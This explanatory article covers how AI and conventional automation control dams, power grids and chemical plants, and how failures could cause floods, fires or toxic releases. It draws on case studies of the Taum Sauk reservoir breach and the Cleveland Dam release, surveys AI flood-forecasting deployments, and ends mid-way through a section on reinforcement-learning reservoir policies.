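# AI control of dams, power grids and chemical plants: how failures could cause floods, fires and pollution

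## How these systems are controlled and where AI enters

Engineers run dams, power grids and chemical plants with operational technology, meaning the computers, sensors and actuators that monitor and move physical equipment. Much of this equipment already works automatically without AI. For example, a chemical reactor can hold its temperature for weeks without anyone adjusting a valve. Trained models are now beginning to advise the engineers or take over some of the control themselves. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that US infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its failures. They name power cuts and loss of water supply as consequences. A failure can also release the water, heat or toxic substances that a site is meant to contain.

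### From sensor to valve

In a reactor where two chemicals combine and give off heat, a sensor measures the temperature and sends the reading to a local controller, a small industrial computer near the equipment. The controller compares the reading with a set point, the temperature the operators want, then calculates a correction and sends it to an actuator, here a motorised valve on the cooling water. More water flows, the temperature drops, and the next reading starts the cycle again. NIST, the US standards institute, describes this loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) and gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes.

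The most common rule for the correction fits on one line:

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃ de/dt

Here e is the gap between the set point and the reading, and u is the command to the valve. The three terms respond to the current gap, the accumulated gap, and how fast the gap is changing. An engineer tunes the three constants and can work out on paper how the loop will behave near its normal operating point.

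A supervisory system oversees the local controllers. A chemical plant usually has a distributed control system, which coordinates many controllers on one site by sending them set points. Grids and pipelines, whose equipment is far apart, use supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA). A control centre polls its field stations, every five seconds or every minute in NIST's example, and sends commands back over radio, cable or satellite links. Operators monitor the process on screens and can change a set point, or switch to manual mode and move the valve themselves. At a dam the controlled device is a gate, and on a grid it is a circuit breaker, the switch that disconnects a line.

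A fault early in the chain affects the later stages. If the temperature sensor sticks at a low value, the reactor can overheat even when the controller, the supervisory system and the operator all respond correctly to the reading.

### What stands behind the controller

Engineers assume that the chain will sometimes fail, so they put other safeguards behind it. The first is usually an alarm, which only helps if an operator notices it, understands it and has time to act. An interlock is a fixed rule that automatically stops equipment or blocks an action when a measurement crosses a set limit, for instance "no feed above 90 °C". A safety instrumented system has separate sensors, logic and valves, used only to bring the plant to a safe state.

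The degree of separation between safety and control systems varies. NIST notes that designers once kept the two physically apart, with no connection, while some modern products combine them so that they can exchange information. This gives the operator a fuller picture, but a single fault may now affect both systems. Safety instrumented systems are used mainly in chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites. Grids rely instead on protective relays, local devices that can open a breaker without waiting for the control centre.

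Physical protections back up the electronic controls and work without a computer, though each has a limited capacity. A spring-loaded relief valve opens when pressure overcomes the spring. A containment wall around a tank holds what spills. An open spillway carries water past a dam once the reservoir rises to the spillway's lip. A gated spillway, however, needs a person or a control system to order the gates to open.

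A safeguard counts as a protection layer if it can stop an accident by itself, whatever the cause and whatever else has failed. Engineers describe its reliability by the probability of failure on demand, the chance that it does not work when it is needed, and standards group safety functions into "safety integrity levels" on a related scale. If the layers are independent, the arithmetic is simple:

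accident frequency = frequency of the initiating event × the failure probability of each layer

The initiating event is the first failure in the sequence. Suppose a reactor's cooling control fails once in ten years, operators miss one alarm in ten, and the safety system fails one in every hundred times it is needed. The reactor then overheats unchecked 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

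If the alarm and the safety system read the same sensor, and a stuck sensor causes all of the safety system's failures, the alarm will be silent whenever the safety system fails. The figure then rises to once in 1,000 years. If the controller also reads that sensor, one stuck part both starts the accident and disables the electronic defences against it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. The multiplication does not account for it because the formula assumes that failures are independent.

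An AI controller's errors are initiating events too, and the protective layers behind it help only to the extent that they do not share its sensors, software or assumptions. A controller that runs the plant closer to its limits will also trigger those layers more often, which gives them more chances to fail.

### Four kinds of AI and their place in the hierarchy

"AI" in these settings covers at least four different things.

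A forecasting model learns from past records and predicts a quantity, such as tomorrow's river inflow or electricity demand. A person or another system then has to turn that prediction into an action.

An optimiser searches for the settings that best meet a given objective, such as the lowest energy cost, while staying within set limits. It needs a model of the process to predict the effect of each setting, and that model may be learned from data. The best settings are often right at a limit, which leaves little margin if the limit or the model is slightly wrong.

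A reinforcement-learning controller is trained by trial and reward, usually in a simulator. It is a function, normally a neural network, that turns current measurements directly into an action. It replaces the one-line rule above, but it has thousands of constants or more, and no engineer can work out its behaviour by reading them. It may also perform badly under distribution shift, when the real plant differs from the conditions it was trained in.

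A language-model agent is a large language model that reads the state of a system and uses software tools to act on it. It is trained mostly on text, so any ability to operate a reactor or a reservoir comes from its general knowledge, its instructions and the readings it receives.

Any of the four can be used in an advisory role or for closed-loop control. In advisory use, the AI recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. In closed-loop control, the controller measures the process and acts on it without a person approving each action, even if an operator is watching and could step in. The person in advisory use is a safeguard only if they have enough time and a source of information other than the AI to notice a bad recommendation. Advisory use therefore suits a reservoir release planned hours ahead but cannot work for a control loop that cycles in milliseconds.

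In joint guidance on AI in operational technology, the US and Australian cyber security agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) give example AI uses for each level of a standard hierarchy called the Purdue model.

| Level | Equipment | Example AI uses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Supply data for training models |
| 1 | Local controllers | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance loads or help keep a known safe state |
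| 2 | Supervisory systems and operator screens for one process | Predictive models that pick up early signs of equipment trouble and alert operators |
| 3 | Site-wide supervision and data archives | Maintenance forecasts, recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5 | Business networks | Language models and agents for business processes, analysis of plant data |

Forecasting models therefore appear at levels 1 to 3, and language models and agents at levels 4 and 5, several levels above the valves. The table omits optimisers and reinforcement-learning controllers, but the signals they send suggest where they belong. An optimiser that calculates set points for other controllers belongs at level 2 or 3. A reinforcement-learning controller belongs at level 1 if it moves a valve directly, or at level 2 if it passes set points down.

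Industrial companies may already be moving AI from supporting roles into the control loop. Lee (2026) reports this shift in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, and says that some companies are exploring AI agents for battery, solar and wind farms. Lee runs Dragos, a company that sells security monitoring for such sites, and gives no figures for how common this is.

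### How a bad command becomes a flood, a fire or a toxic release

A command can be wrong, missing or late, and physics decides how much that matters.

A delay alone can cause a dam to fail. During a flood, the gates may have to open hours before the reservoir is full, because they can release only so much water at a time. If the order comes too late, the water keeps rising even with every gate fully open. Water that flows over the top of an earth dam washes away the material beneath it, and once a breach forms, the reservoir drains into the valley.

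When a power line falls into dry grass, a breaker should disconnect it within a fraction of a second. If the breaker never receives the command to open, the line stays live and the arc can set the grass alight. Lost signals can also cause damage far from the original fault. In an example from NIST, the radio network that carries a grid's control signals fails, a large generator has to go offline, a substation loses power, and the imbalance spreads into a wide-area blackout. Refineries and wastewater plants are among the sites that then lose electricity, and a wastewater plant without power may discharge raw sewage.

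In the chemical reactor, a wrong command might turn the cooling water down when it should go up. As a rough rule of thumb, the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise, while the heat removed by cooling grows only in proportion to the temperature difference between the reactor and the coolant. Past a certain temperature, the cooling cannot catch up even at full flow, so a correct command no longer helps. Pressure builds and the relief valve opens. That may keep the vessel from bursting, but the toxic vapour goes into the air unless the vent leads to a scrubber or a catch tank.

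### What the incident record shows

Incident databases and news coverage up to early December 2026 have yielded no case in which investigators traced environmental damage to a machine-learned controller at a dam, on a power grid or in a chemical plant. This is reassuring only to the extent that those records are reliable.

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of incidents drawn mainly from news reports. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the database's definition of an incident includes harm or near harm to the environment, as well as to people and property. A project at MIT uses a language model to rate these incidents for ten kinds of harm, and had covered roughly 1,500 of them by mid-2026. An undated page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* lists one incident with direct environmental damage rated above "negligible".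 The count doesn't show whether a plant controller was involved.

Giudici, Sarabia and Vei (2026), in *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, analysed the tracker's data from June 2026. Environmental harm had the lowest direct severity score of the ten, at 0.2499, against 0.3588 for malicious content. Their abstract lists environmental harm among the highest for "concentration", which can make it seem severe. Concentration measures how unevenly incidents are spread across the severity ratings, and environmental incidents are clustered at the low end. Giudici and colleagues caution that a high concentration value does not mean severe harm.

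The severity ratings are imprecise. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, estimated from spot checks that about a fifth of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Human raters don't agree well either. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts who rated ten incidents had an agreement score of 0.31 on severity, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. "A single incident" is therefore best read as "very few".

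Newer entries look similar. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, sorts the 148 incidents added to the database from May to July 2026 into ten groups, none of which is for industrial control. The group for physical systems has 18 entries and covers systems such as robotaxis, delivery robots and autonomous vessels. Atherton, who edits the database, warns that such counts partly reflect what the editors chose to research. The months since July are even less well covered.

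The record probably misses some incidents. Journalists cover only some of them, and not all of those reach the database, as its editor told TIME. Companies seldom volunteer them. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to US securities filings and found that the companies involved had reported 33 themselves. Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft accounted for 76% of the matched incidents, and none of them is mainly a utility or a chemical maker. Allmendinger and colleagues note that the EU requires providers of high-risk AI to report serious incidents to the authorities but not to the public.

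*Incorporating AI Incident Reporting into Telecommunications Law and Policy* (2025) blames voluntary, general-purpose databases for the underreporting of AI incidents in critical infrastructure. The AI Incident Database has no field for the affected sector, according to *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025), so users cannot simply filter it for dams. An AI error at an industrial site could be recorded as a faulty valve because, Lee writes, too many operators collect too little data to establish what caused an incident.

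These gaps matter less for large disasters than for small ones, because a dam breach or a refinery fire makes the news whatever its cause, while a minor spill may not. But even a complete record with no accidents would prove little so far. If a technology runs for n plant-years without an accident, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that a controller causes fewer than one accident in 10,000 plant-years would take about 30,000 plant-years without an accident, and no public source counts the plant-years that AI controllers have run.

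Most of the evidence therefore has to come from accidents under conventional automation, deployed AI systems and simulator experiments. The accidents, which involved no AI, show how sensors, controllers and backups fail together and what then happens to the water or fuel. These findings are also relevant to AI control, because a stuck gauge causes errors in a neural network as readily as in a one-line rule. The accidents don't show the errors that a learned controller itself introduces. Evidence about those errors comes from deployed AI systems, where most published results are from the companies involved, and from simulators, where a model can cause a plant to fail without harming anyone.

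## Taum Sauk, 2005: automatic pumping overtops a reservoir

Taum Sauk is a hydroelectric plant in the hills of Missouri. Before dawn on 14 December 2005, its pumps overfilled a mountaintop reservoir, the dam gave way, and the flood scoured a strip of forest down to bare rock. The plant ran on ordinary industrial controllers, without AI. They followed their program correctly, but the water-level reading they received was more than a metre too low.

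The plant stores energy by using two pumps at night to fill an upper reservoir from a lower one. By day the water runs back down through the same machines to generate up to 450 megawatts. The owner, AmerenUE, ran the site remotely. A dispatcher in St Louis gave instructions to operators at another dam, who started and stopped the machines. No river feeds the upper reservoir, so its designers left out a spillway and relied on the pumps stopping before it overflowed.

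The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates US hydropower dams, sent staff to investigate and also appointed a panel of three outside engineers. FERC's *Report of Findings on the Overtopping and Embankment Breach* (2006) is the staff's account. The panel's report, *Taum Sauk Upper Dam Breach* (Hendron, Ehasz and Paul, 2006), concentrated on the technical causes.

### A shrinking margin and a moving sensor

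The upper dam was a ring of dumped rock two kilometres around, with a three-metre concrete wall on top. Other dams of this type used such a wall to hold back waves, but at Taum Sauk the full reservoir stood about two metres up the wall every day. The rock had settled unevenly by 30 to 60 cm since 1963, so the top of the wall was no longer level. A survey in November 2004 put the lowest panel at 1,596.99 feet above sea level.

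That autumn AmerenUE covered the inside of the reservoir with a plastic liner to stop leaks, and replaced the level sensors during the same outage. The old painted gauge had sunk about a foot along with the wall, so when it showed 1,596 feet the water was at 1,595. The new sensors initially showed the true level. AmerenUE kept 1,596 as the full mark, so the water now rose a foot (30 cm) higher. According to FERC, this halved the usual margin below the lowest panel from 60 cm to 30 cm, and watermarks suggest that the margin was often only 8 cm.

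The new sensors measured pressure near the bottom of the reservoir. A pressure sensor registers only the weight of the water above it, so the program has to add the sensor's own height:

water level = height of the sensor + depth of water above it

The program treated the sensors' height as fixed. The sensors sat inside long plastic piping on the sloping wall. Because bolts would have pierced the new liner, the installers fastened the pipes to two steel cables anchored only at the top and bottom. Water rushing in from the pumps worked the pipes loose. As they bowed sideways, their lower ends slid up the slope, carrying the sensors with them. A sensor that rises by a metre has a metre less water above it, so the calculated level falls by a metre even though the real level has not changed.

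The first warning came on 25 September 2005, when the remnants of Hurricane Rita drove waves over the wall. A worker compared the sight to "Niagara Falls". The water cut gullies up to 30 cm deep at the foot of the wall, and staff filled them with five truckloads of gravel. Two days later they found that the reservoir was fuller than the sensors indicated. They stopped using one of the three sensors, which disagreed with the other two, and set the software to add 0.4 feet (12 cm) to the average of the remaining pair.

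In early October, staff saw that the pipes had come loose and realized this made the readings too low. AmerenUE lowered the automatic stop for the last pump by two feet (60 cm), to 1,594 feet, "so that we won't pump over the reservoir walls", according to an internal email. Engineers designed a stronger mounting within weeks, but the company had trouble booking a diver and postponed the repair until spring. Meanwhile, staff checked the sensor readings against a painted gauge once a week.

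The lower stopping level allowed for 91 cm of sensor error, but the error was growing. On the morning of 13 December, a separate pressure gauge in the pipe down to the power station showed the water 1.28 m (4.2 feet) higher than the level sensors did, a difference larger than the allowance.

Both pumps were running that night when, at about 23:20, the indicated water level fell by 46 cm in one minute. The first pump stopped at about 04:40. FERC calculated from the volume pumped that water began to pour over the lowest panel at 04:55, while Hendron and colleagues put the start at about 05:07, when the measured rise slowed. At 05:15 an operator stopped the second pump by hand, following instructions to stop it just short of the automatic limit. The display showed 1,593.7 feet, a metre below the lowest point of the wall, but the true level was about 20 cm above that point and the dam was already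 failing.

The operator could not act as an independent safeguard, because the display and the controller used the same sensors.

### Why the backup did not stop the pump

A second system should have caught the error. Two metal probes hung in their own pipe near the top of the reservoir. When water touched a probe, it completed an electrical circuit, and a relay stopped the pumps. In November 2004, both probes hung below the lowest point of the wall, and either one could trigger the stop.

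The probes were also at almost the same height as the normal full water level, so they interfered with ordinary operation. On 30 November 2004 one of them tripped a pump. The next day a consulting engineer added a delay, so that a probe had to stay wet for 60 seconds to trip a pump, and went to raise the probes. AmerenUE's drawings from that December show them still just below the lowest panel. By late September 2005 they were well above it, and investigators could not establish when or why someone had moved them.

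| Item | Height relative to the lowest point of the wall |
|---|---|
| Probes as first installed | 30 cm and 24 cm below |
| Last pump's automatic stop from October 2005 | 91 cm below |
| Level on the display when the last pump stopped | 100 cm below |
| Lower probe as found | 12 cm above |
| Top of the wall where the dam broke | 12 to 15 cm above |
| Upper probe as found | 21 cm above |
| Estimated true peak level | about 22 cm above |
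| Top of the wall beside the probes | 31 cm above |

The last row helps explain the mistake. The wall had settled less at the probes than elsewhere. Someone standing there would have seen the upper probe 10 cm below the top of the wall, which looks safe, but Hendron and colleagues counted 33 panels lower than that probe.

The consulting engineer also changed the logic so that the pumps stopped only if both probes were wet. The panel's main text dates the change to December 2004 and its chronology to February 2005. The engineer had made the same change to the probes that guard against low water, apparently to prevent false trips, and said he or she changed the high-water pair for consistency.

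On 14 December the water rose past the lower probe. It either never reached the upper probe or did not keep it wet for a full minute, and estimates of the peak water level are too rough to tell which. The pump kept running. No alarm sounded, because only the upper probe was connected to the alarm. Tests after the accident showed that both probes and their relays worked.

### The arithmetic of voting

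Engineers call a rule for combining several sensors "voting". Suppose each probe fails to detect high water one time in 100, independently of the other. If either probe can stop the pumps, both have to fail before the stop does:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

If the stop needs both probes, it works only when neither fails:

1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.0199, or about 1 in 50

On paper, the change in logic made the backup about 200 times more likely to fail, and less reliable than a single probe. The benefit was fewer false trips. If each probe gives a false signal on one day in 100, the pumps stop needlessly on about one day in 50 when either probe can stop them, and on one day in 10,000 when both must agree. A third probe would have eased this trade-off. If any two of three must agree, the backup misses high water about once in 3,400 times, and false trips are equally rare.

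None of these figures applies if both probes hang too high. The one-in-100 failure rate covers broken wires and dirty contacts, and it assumes that the water reaches the probe before it reaches the top of the wall. Let c be the chance that someone has mounted both probes too high. The either-probe stop then fails to prevent overtopping with probability

c + (1 − c) × 0.0001

If c is one in 100, the result is just over one in 100, so the second probe adds almost nothing. At Taum Sauk c was effectively 1. No voting rule can remove this kind of common-cause failure, because even if the probes in those positions had worked perfectly, water would have flowed over the lowest panels before reaching the probes.

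The voting rule may still have determined whether the dam broke. FERC calculated that if either probe alone could have stopped the pump after a ten-second delay, the lower probe would have done so and kept the peak water level about 9 cm lower, roughly level with the top of the wall where the breach opened. The lowest panel, elsewhere on the ring, survived far deeper overflow that morning. Wind-driven waves would still have splashed over, so it is plausible but far from certain that the dam would have survived.

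### From overflow to flood

Water falling from the wall hit the narrow crest at about 7.6 metres a second and dug out the rock beneath the wall's footing. Once a section of the wall tipped over, about 200 cubic metres a second could pour through the gap. The fill was unusually easy to erode, with up to 45% sand and finer material in places. Hendron and colleagues contrast it with Cabin Creek, a pumped-storage dam in Colorado from the same period, where pumps also overfilled the reservoir but the well-compacted rock and gentler slope held. The panel also concluded that a spillway able to carry the flow of both pumps would have prevented the failure at Taum Sauk.

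The flow peaked at 273,000 cubic feet (about 7,700 cubic metres) a second within ten minutes of the breach. The reservoir released about 5.3 million cubic metres of water and was empty within 25 minutes. The flood destroyed the home of a state park superintendent and swept away the family of five. All survived, though the three children needed hospital treatment. Johnson's Shut-Ins State Park, which has nearly 250,000 visitors a year, was almost deserted that December morning. The lower reservoir was nearly empty because the plant had just pumped its water uphill, so it caught most of the flood before it reached the town of Lesterville.

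The water destroyed more than 100 hectares of forest and removed all the soil from a strip of mountainside about 180 metres wide, which FERC expected to stay bare. Boulders and debris reshaped the bed of the East Fork Black River, and state officials reported muddy water more than 30 km downstream. Sediment buried the park's fens, spring-fed wetlands with rare plants. Fine clay stayed suspended in the lower reservoir for weeks, and in January 2006 AmerenUE treated the water with alum compounds to make the particles clump and sink.

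The effects on wildlife are less certain. FERC inferred from the river's condition that the flood had probably killed most of the insects and other small invertebrates in the park's stretch and washed most surviving fish into the lower reservoir. Nobody had reported dead fish, and botanists had to wait for spring to see which plants would come up.

AmerenUE settled with FERC in October 2006 for $15 million, including a $10 million civil penalty, and with the state of Missouri in 2007 for about $180 million.

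### Changes without checks

Both investigations trace the technical faults to how AmerenUE handled changes. The company had no formal procedure for altering the control software. Whoever made a change decided how much to test it, and investigators found no document explaining the 60-second delay or the both-probe rule. In September 2005 a programmer left two letters out of a variable name, which disconnected the probes from one pump's shutdown logic. On the night of the breach, that pump had already stopped when the water reached the probes, so the error had no effect, but it went unnoticed until the investigation afterwards.

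The company had the information it needed to see the danger. Its surveyors had measured the lowest panel in the same month that the new sensors went in. On 7 October an employee wrote in an email that the lower probe should have responded to the high water of late September. The employee treated this as a puzzle about the probe and did not compare its height with that of the low panels in the email. AmerenUE did not tell FERC about the September overtopping or the loose pipes.

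FERC's oversight also had gaps. Its regional office classed the liner project as maintenance and returned the plans without comment. The drawing of the sensor pipes in the final construction report left out changes that the installers had made on site. The probe heights that FERC received in December 2004 matched this drawing, which put the probes below the lowest panel. A reviewer working from these papers would have concluded that the backup could still stop the pumps in time.

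### Cleveland Dam, 2020: a wrong command

The program at Taum Sauk was correct but acted on a wrong measurement, whereas the owner of the Cleveland Dam in North Vancouver, British Columbia, blamed the program itself. The dam's spillway gate is a hollow steel drum, 21 metres wide and 7 metres high, that floats in a chamber of water. When the control system drains the chamber, the gate sinks and the reservoir spills over it. According to the case study *Cleveland Dam (British Columbia, 2020)*, an automatic system routinely moved the gate to hold the reservoir or the river at a steady level.

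On 1 October 2020, during maintenance, the gate sank without warning shortly before 13:40. The flow in the Capilano River rose from 50 to 325 cubic metres a second, and the water at a gauge just below the dam rose from 1.8 to 4 metres. People fishing in the canyon had a few minutes to get out. The current swept away at least five, and a father and son died.

A week later Metro Vancouver, the regional authority that owns the dam, named human error in programming the gate's control system as the clearest contributing factor. It dismissed three employees that month. Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Updates* do not describe the error, so outsiders cannot tell whether it was a wrong number, a faulty sequence or a test setting left in place. The updates record that police and prosecutors brought no charges, and that a survey of sensitive sites along the river found no stranded fish. The dam was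 undamaged, so the release ended when the gate closed, and almost all the harm was to people.

The gate had lowered unexpectedly in 2001 and trapped four fishermen. Metro Vancouver then replaced the mechanical controls with an electronic system. The new system caused several uncontrolled releases while engineers were commissioning it in about 2002, as CTV News' *'Human error,' computer system responsible for fatal spill from B.C. dam* reports. The provincial workplace safety agency ordered a risk assessment and safety measures, including, according to CTV, an alarm to warn people of rising water. Metro Vancouver added a river gauge, duplicate measurements and alarms for its own staff, but decided against a public warning system. Safety reviews in 2009 and 2016 recommended one, according to CTV News' *Most recent reports show Metro Vancouver fell behind safety recommendations* (2021). Metro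 Vancouver maintained that it had complied with the agency's orders.

Public alarms were installed along the river in 2021, and an emergency override was added to the gate. The permanent warning system has taken longer. The case study's timeline puts the start of a second round of public consultation in 2024, while Metro Vancouver's *Cleveland Dam Safety Enhancements Program* puts it in early 2026.

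New control systems preceded the trouble at both dams. Taum Sauk breached 13 months after the sensors were replaced, and the 2002 releases at Cleveland Dam happened while the new system was being commissioned. An operator who installs an AI controller would go through a similar period, with new sensors, limits and alarm settings that staff have not yet tested together.

### What AI would have changed

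A learned controller at Taum Sauk would have received the same false water-level readings. If engineers had trained it in a simulator where the sensors were always accurate, a reading more than a metre too low would have been a distribution shift, and nothing in its training would have prepared it to stop early. A reward for stored energy would have encouraged it to fill the reservoir to the limit. The probes were separate from the controller, so they would still have hung too high. At Cleveland Dam, people would still have to write the limits and maintenance modes around a learned gate controller, and could make programming errors in them.

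One advantage of the old controller was that when AmerenUE's staff lost confidence in the readings, they could edit a single number to make the pumps stop at a lower water level. A neural network that controls pumps directly has no such number unless its designers add a separate limit.

Software that compared the sensor readings with other information would have had a better chance of catching the fault. With both pumps running, the reservoir normally rose about 30 cm every six to eight minutes. On 11 December the indicated level rose only 5 cm in 20 minutes of pumping, when it should have risen nearly 90 cm. FERC notes that the system recorded such anomalies but had no alarm for them, and that an alarm might have led an operator to investigate. A fixed rule would have been enough for this check, as would a running estimate of the level from the volume pumped. FERC later calculated the level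 this way, using a corrected starting level, and estimated that the water reached the lowest panel about 20 minutes before the dam failed.

AI might have made better use of the gauge in the pipe to the power station. The gauge gave a usable level only when the machines were idle, and the gap between its readings and those of the reservoir sensors widened in warm months and closed again in winter. An alarm with a fixed limit on that gap could have gone off falsely all summer, but a model trained on several years of data might have learned the seasonal pattern. On 13 December, the plant was idle for more than nine hours while the readings differed by 1.28 metres.

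But the new sensors had been in place for only a year, and their readings were erratic from August. A model retrained on the autumn's data could have learned to treat the jumps as normal. A majority vote would also have failed, because it would have rejected the one gauge that was nearly right. The two remaining level sensors agreed with each other because they had moved together in one pipe, and the dry probes seemed to confirm their readings.

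Someone would also have had to act on a correct alarm. AmerenUE's staff had known for ten weeks that the pipes were loose but kept filling the reservoir. An AI monitor with the power to stop the pumps could have overridden that decision, unless it tripped falsely so often that someone added a delay, as the engineer had done with the probes.

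## AI in reservoir and flood-gate decisions

Most AI now used at dams forecasts how much water will flow into a reservoir, and some recommends how much to release. A person normally still gives the order to move the gates. Water released too early is lost for supply and power generation, but waiting too long can flood the valley or overtop the dam. Operators of a reservoir on a river cannot switch off the inflow, whereas at Taum Sauk, stopping the pumps in time would have ended the danger.

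### Release advice in Ningbo and on the Wujiang

Ningbo, a port city in eastern China, has to save water for dry months and also leave room in its reservoirs for typhoon rain. An AI model for the Yongjiang river basin uses rainfall forecasts and current water levels to calculate how much water to release, how much the reservoirs can store later, and how much room will remain when the flood peaks. It updates this advice every five minutes. According to Global Times' *Chinese cities turn to AI forecasts, smart radar networks* (2026), computing a full flood-control scenario now takes five to ten seconds, down from five to ten minutes. A "digital twin", a live computer model of the river system, shows dispatchers which of the city's 16 main flood-control reservoirs are nearly full, and they then adjust the releases.

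Global Times is a state newspaper and took these details from CCTV, the state broadcaster. The only gain it reports is speed, and it gives no figures for the accuracy of the advice or the flooding prevented. *Smart technological urban flood management strategies are must do* (2026), a study of Ningbo's digital twin, found that the twin performed well in typhoons In-Fa (2021) and Muifa (2022). But the study lists adding AI to the platform as future work, so those results are not a test of the AI model.

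The speed could still be useful. In five minutes, a computer can now run at least 30 scenarios instead of one, enough to test a range of rainfall forecasts and choose a release that copes with the wettest. Global Times does not say whether Ningbo does this. But fast updates make the dispatchers' job harder. If the model produces a separate recommendation for each of the 16 reservoirs every five minutes, dispatchers receive 192 an hour and have little time to check any of them.

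The Wujiang, a large tributary of the Yangtze, has a chain of hydropower stations with a total capacity of about 8,700 megawatts. Their operator, Huadian Wujiang, also runs wind and solar farms. Its AI platform forecasts rain, river flow, wind and sunshine 15 days ahead, and staff use the forecasts to plan generation so that hydropower fills the gaps left by wind and solar. *依靠AI大模型 乌江流域的“水风光”被精确“读懂”* (2026), an article by the state news agency Xinhua, reports that inflow forecasts for the chain are 94.1% accurate, four percentage points better than in the previous year's flood season. The article gives no source for the figure and does not define accuracy. It describes how staff plan power generation but does not say who orders flood releases.

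Average accuracy across all days is a poor measure of how well forecasts predict floods, because most days have no flood. A forecast that is 95% accurate on 99 days and 50% accurate on the day of a flood still averages more than 94%.

### Other deployments

AI is usually used for forecasting elsewhere too. The US Bureau of Reclamation, which runs large dams in the western states, is evaluating AI inflow forecasts for uses that include flood control, according to Upstream Tech, which supplies the forecasts (*Integrating and evaluating AI forecasts for Bureau of Reclamation*, 2026).

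Dam offices in Japan turned to AI partly because they are short of staff. During floods, employees in Akita Prefecture used to enter forecast data by hand while also operating the dams and notifying other agencies. The prefecture's new system predicts inflow up to 96 hours ahead. According to Akita Prefecture's *AIを活用したダム流入量予測システム導入*, the system is meant to help staff decide on early releases, and so avoid or delay emergency ones.

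Heavy rain reaches the reservoir at the Yokokawa Dam in Yamagata, Japan, very quickly because the slopes are steep and the soil holds little water. In *横川ダムにおけるAI技術を活用した洪水予測システムの構築及び運用上の課題について*, Sato and Togashi describe two forecasting models built for the dam. One uses AI, and the other continually corrects a conventional runoff model against observations. Operators can compare the two, although bad rainfall data would cause errors in both.

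South Korea completed an AI-based safety system at 37 dams in April 2026. The system monitors the dams but does not decide water releases. The OECD's incident monitor classifies the project as an "AI hazard" in *AI-Based Dam Safety Management System Deployed Across South Korea* (2026), although it found no malfunction or harm. The database's count of "hazards" therefore includes projects where nothing dangerous happened.

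The closest case to direct AI control involves turbines, which usually pass far less water than flood gates can. PVO-Vesivoima, a Finnish hydropower company, uses an AI module linked to the industrial controller that regulates its turbines. According to *AI-driven tech revolutionizes power gen regulation*, an account by the supplier, Rockwell Automation, the module provides the fast response that Finland's grid operator requires from plants that sell reserve power.

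A search of public sources up to early December 2026 found no dam where an AI opens the flood gates without a person's order. Conventional controllers already move gates automatically at dams such as Cleveland Dam, so the machinery for it exists.

### How a forecast error uses up time

The water in a reservoir follows a simple balance:

change in storage = (inflow − release) × time

Suppose a reservoir has room for another 20 million cubic metres and operators are releasing 500 cubic metres a second. If inflow matches the forecast of 800 cubic metres a second, the reservoir gains 300 a second and fills in about 18.5 hours. If inflow is instead 1,500, less than twice the forecast, the reservoir gains 1,000 a second and fills in about 5.6 hours, 70% sooner.

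Operators have to start raising the release well before the reservoir is full, because a sudden release can drown people downstream. Suppose they are allowed to raise it by at most 400 cubic metres a second each hour. Going from 500 to 1,500 then takes two and a half hours, during which the reservoir gains another 4.5 million cubic metres. They must therefore start when it has gained 15.5 million cubic metres, after 4.3 hours. Operators relying on the forecast would think they could wait about 18 hours.

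With a five-minute cycle, the system updates about 50 times in those 4.3 hours, but every update repeats the error if it uses the same rainfall forecast. Measured water levels can expose the error. If the reservoir covers 10 square kilometres, the level should rise 11 cm in the first hour according to the forecast, but it actually rises 36 cm. Operators can rearrange the balance to calculate the true inflow from the level and the release. They can do this without AI, but only with a working level gauge, which Taum Sauk lacked.

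Operators can also plan for more than one forecast. JAMSTEC, Japan's marine and earth science agency, hosts a summary of a trial on the Oi River that used an ensemble, a set of rainfall forecasts that differ slightly from one another. When the reservoir is high, the trial's operating rule uses an inflow from roughly the highest quarter of the forecasts, to guard against flooding. When the reservoir is low, it uses the lowest quarter, to save water for power. A single best forecast would not allow this adjustment. Applied to a typhoon in 2018, the rule released water the day before the flood and kept the gate release at the flood's peak within the prescribed 600 cubic metres a second. An index of power output for July to October also rose, by 12.8% in 2018 and 3.7% in 2019.

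### How a computer learns a release policy

Reinforcement learning can produce the release rule itself, called a policy, rather than just a forecast. Japanese engineers have already used it in a system that advises on joint flood releases from two dams, Shijushida and Gosho. The system, described by Hida, Takiguchi and colleagues in *AIを活用したダム操作支援機能のシステム導入*, combines reinforcement learning with a method that imitates examples of good operation.

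DamEnv, a public training environment, makes the process easier to follow. Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues built it for *Gym4ReaL* (2025) with data from Lake Como in northern Italy.

The policy receives the state, a short description of the situation, which in DamEnv consists of the water level, an average of recent demand, and the time of year. It then chooses an action, the release for the coming day in cubic metres per second. A simulator calculates the water balance hour by hour, using recorded inflows and limiting the release to what the outlet can pass at that water level. At the end of the day, the simulator returns a reward, a number that scores the result.

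A typical reward for a reservoir has this form:

reward = −(flood weight × flooding) − (supply weight × shortage) + (power weight × electricity)

DamEnv covers flooding and supply but leaves out electricity. Its shortage penalty is the part of demand that the release does not meet. It also adds a penalty of 1 for each day when the water level rises above the flood threshold or falls below a low-water threshold. Two further terms penalise releases above demand and requests that the outlet cannot carry out.

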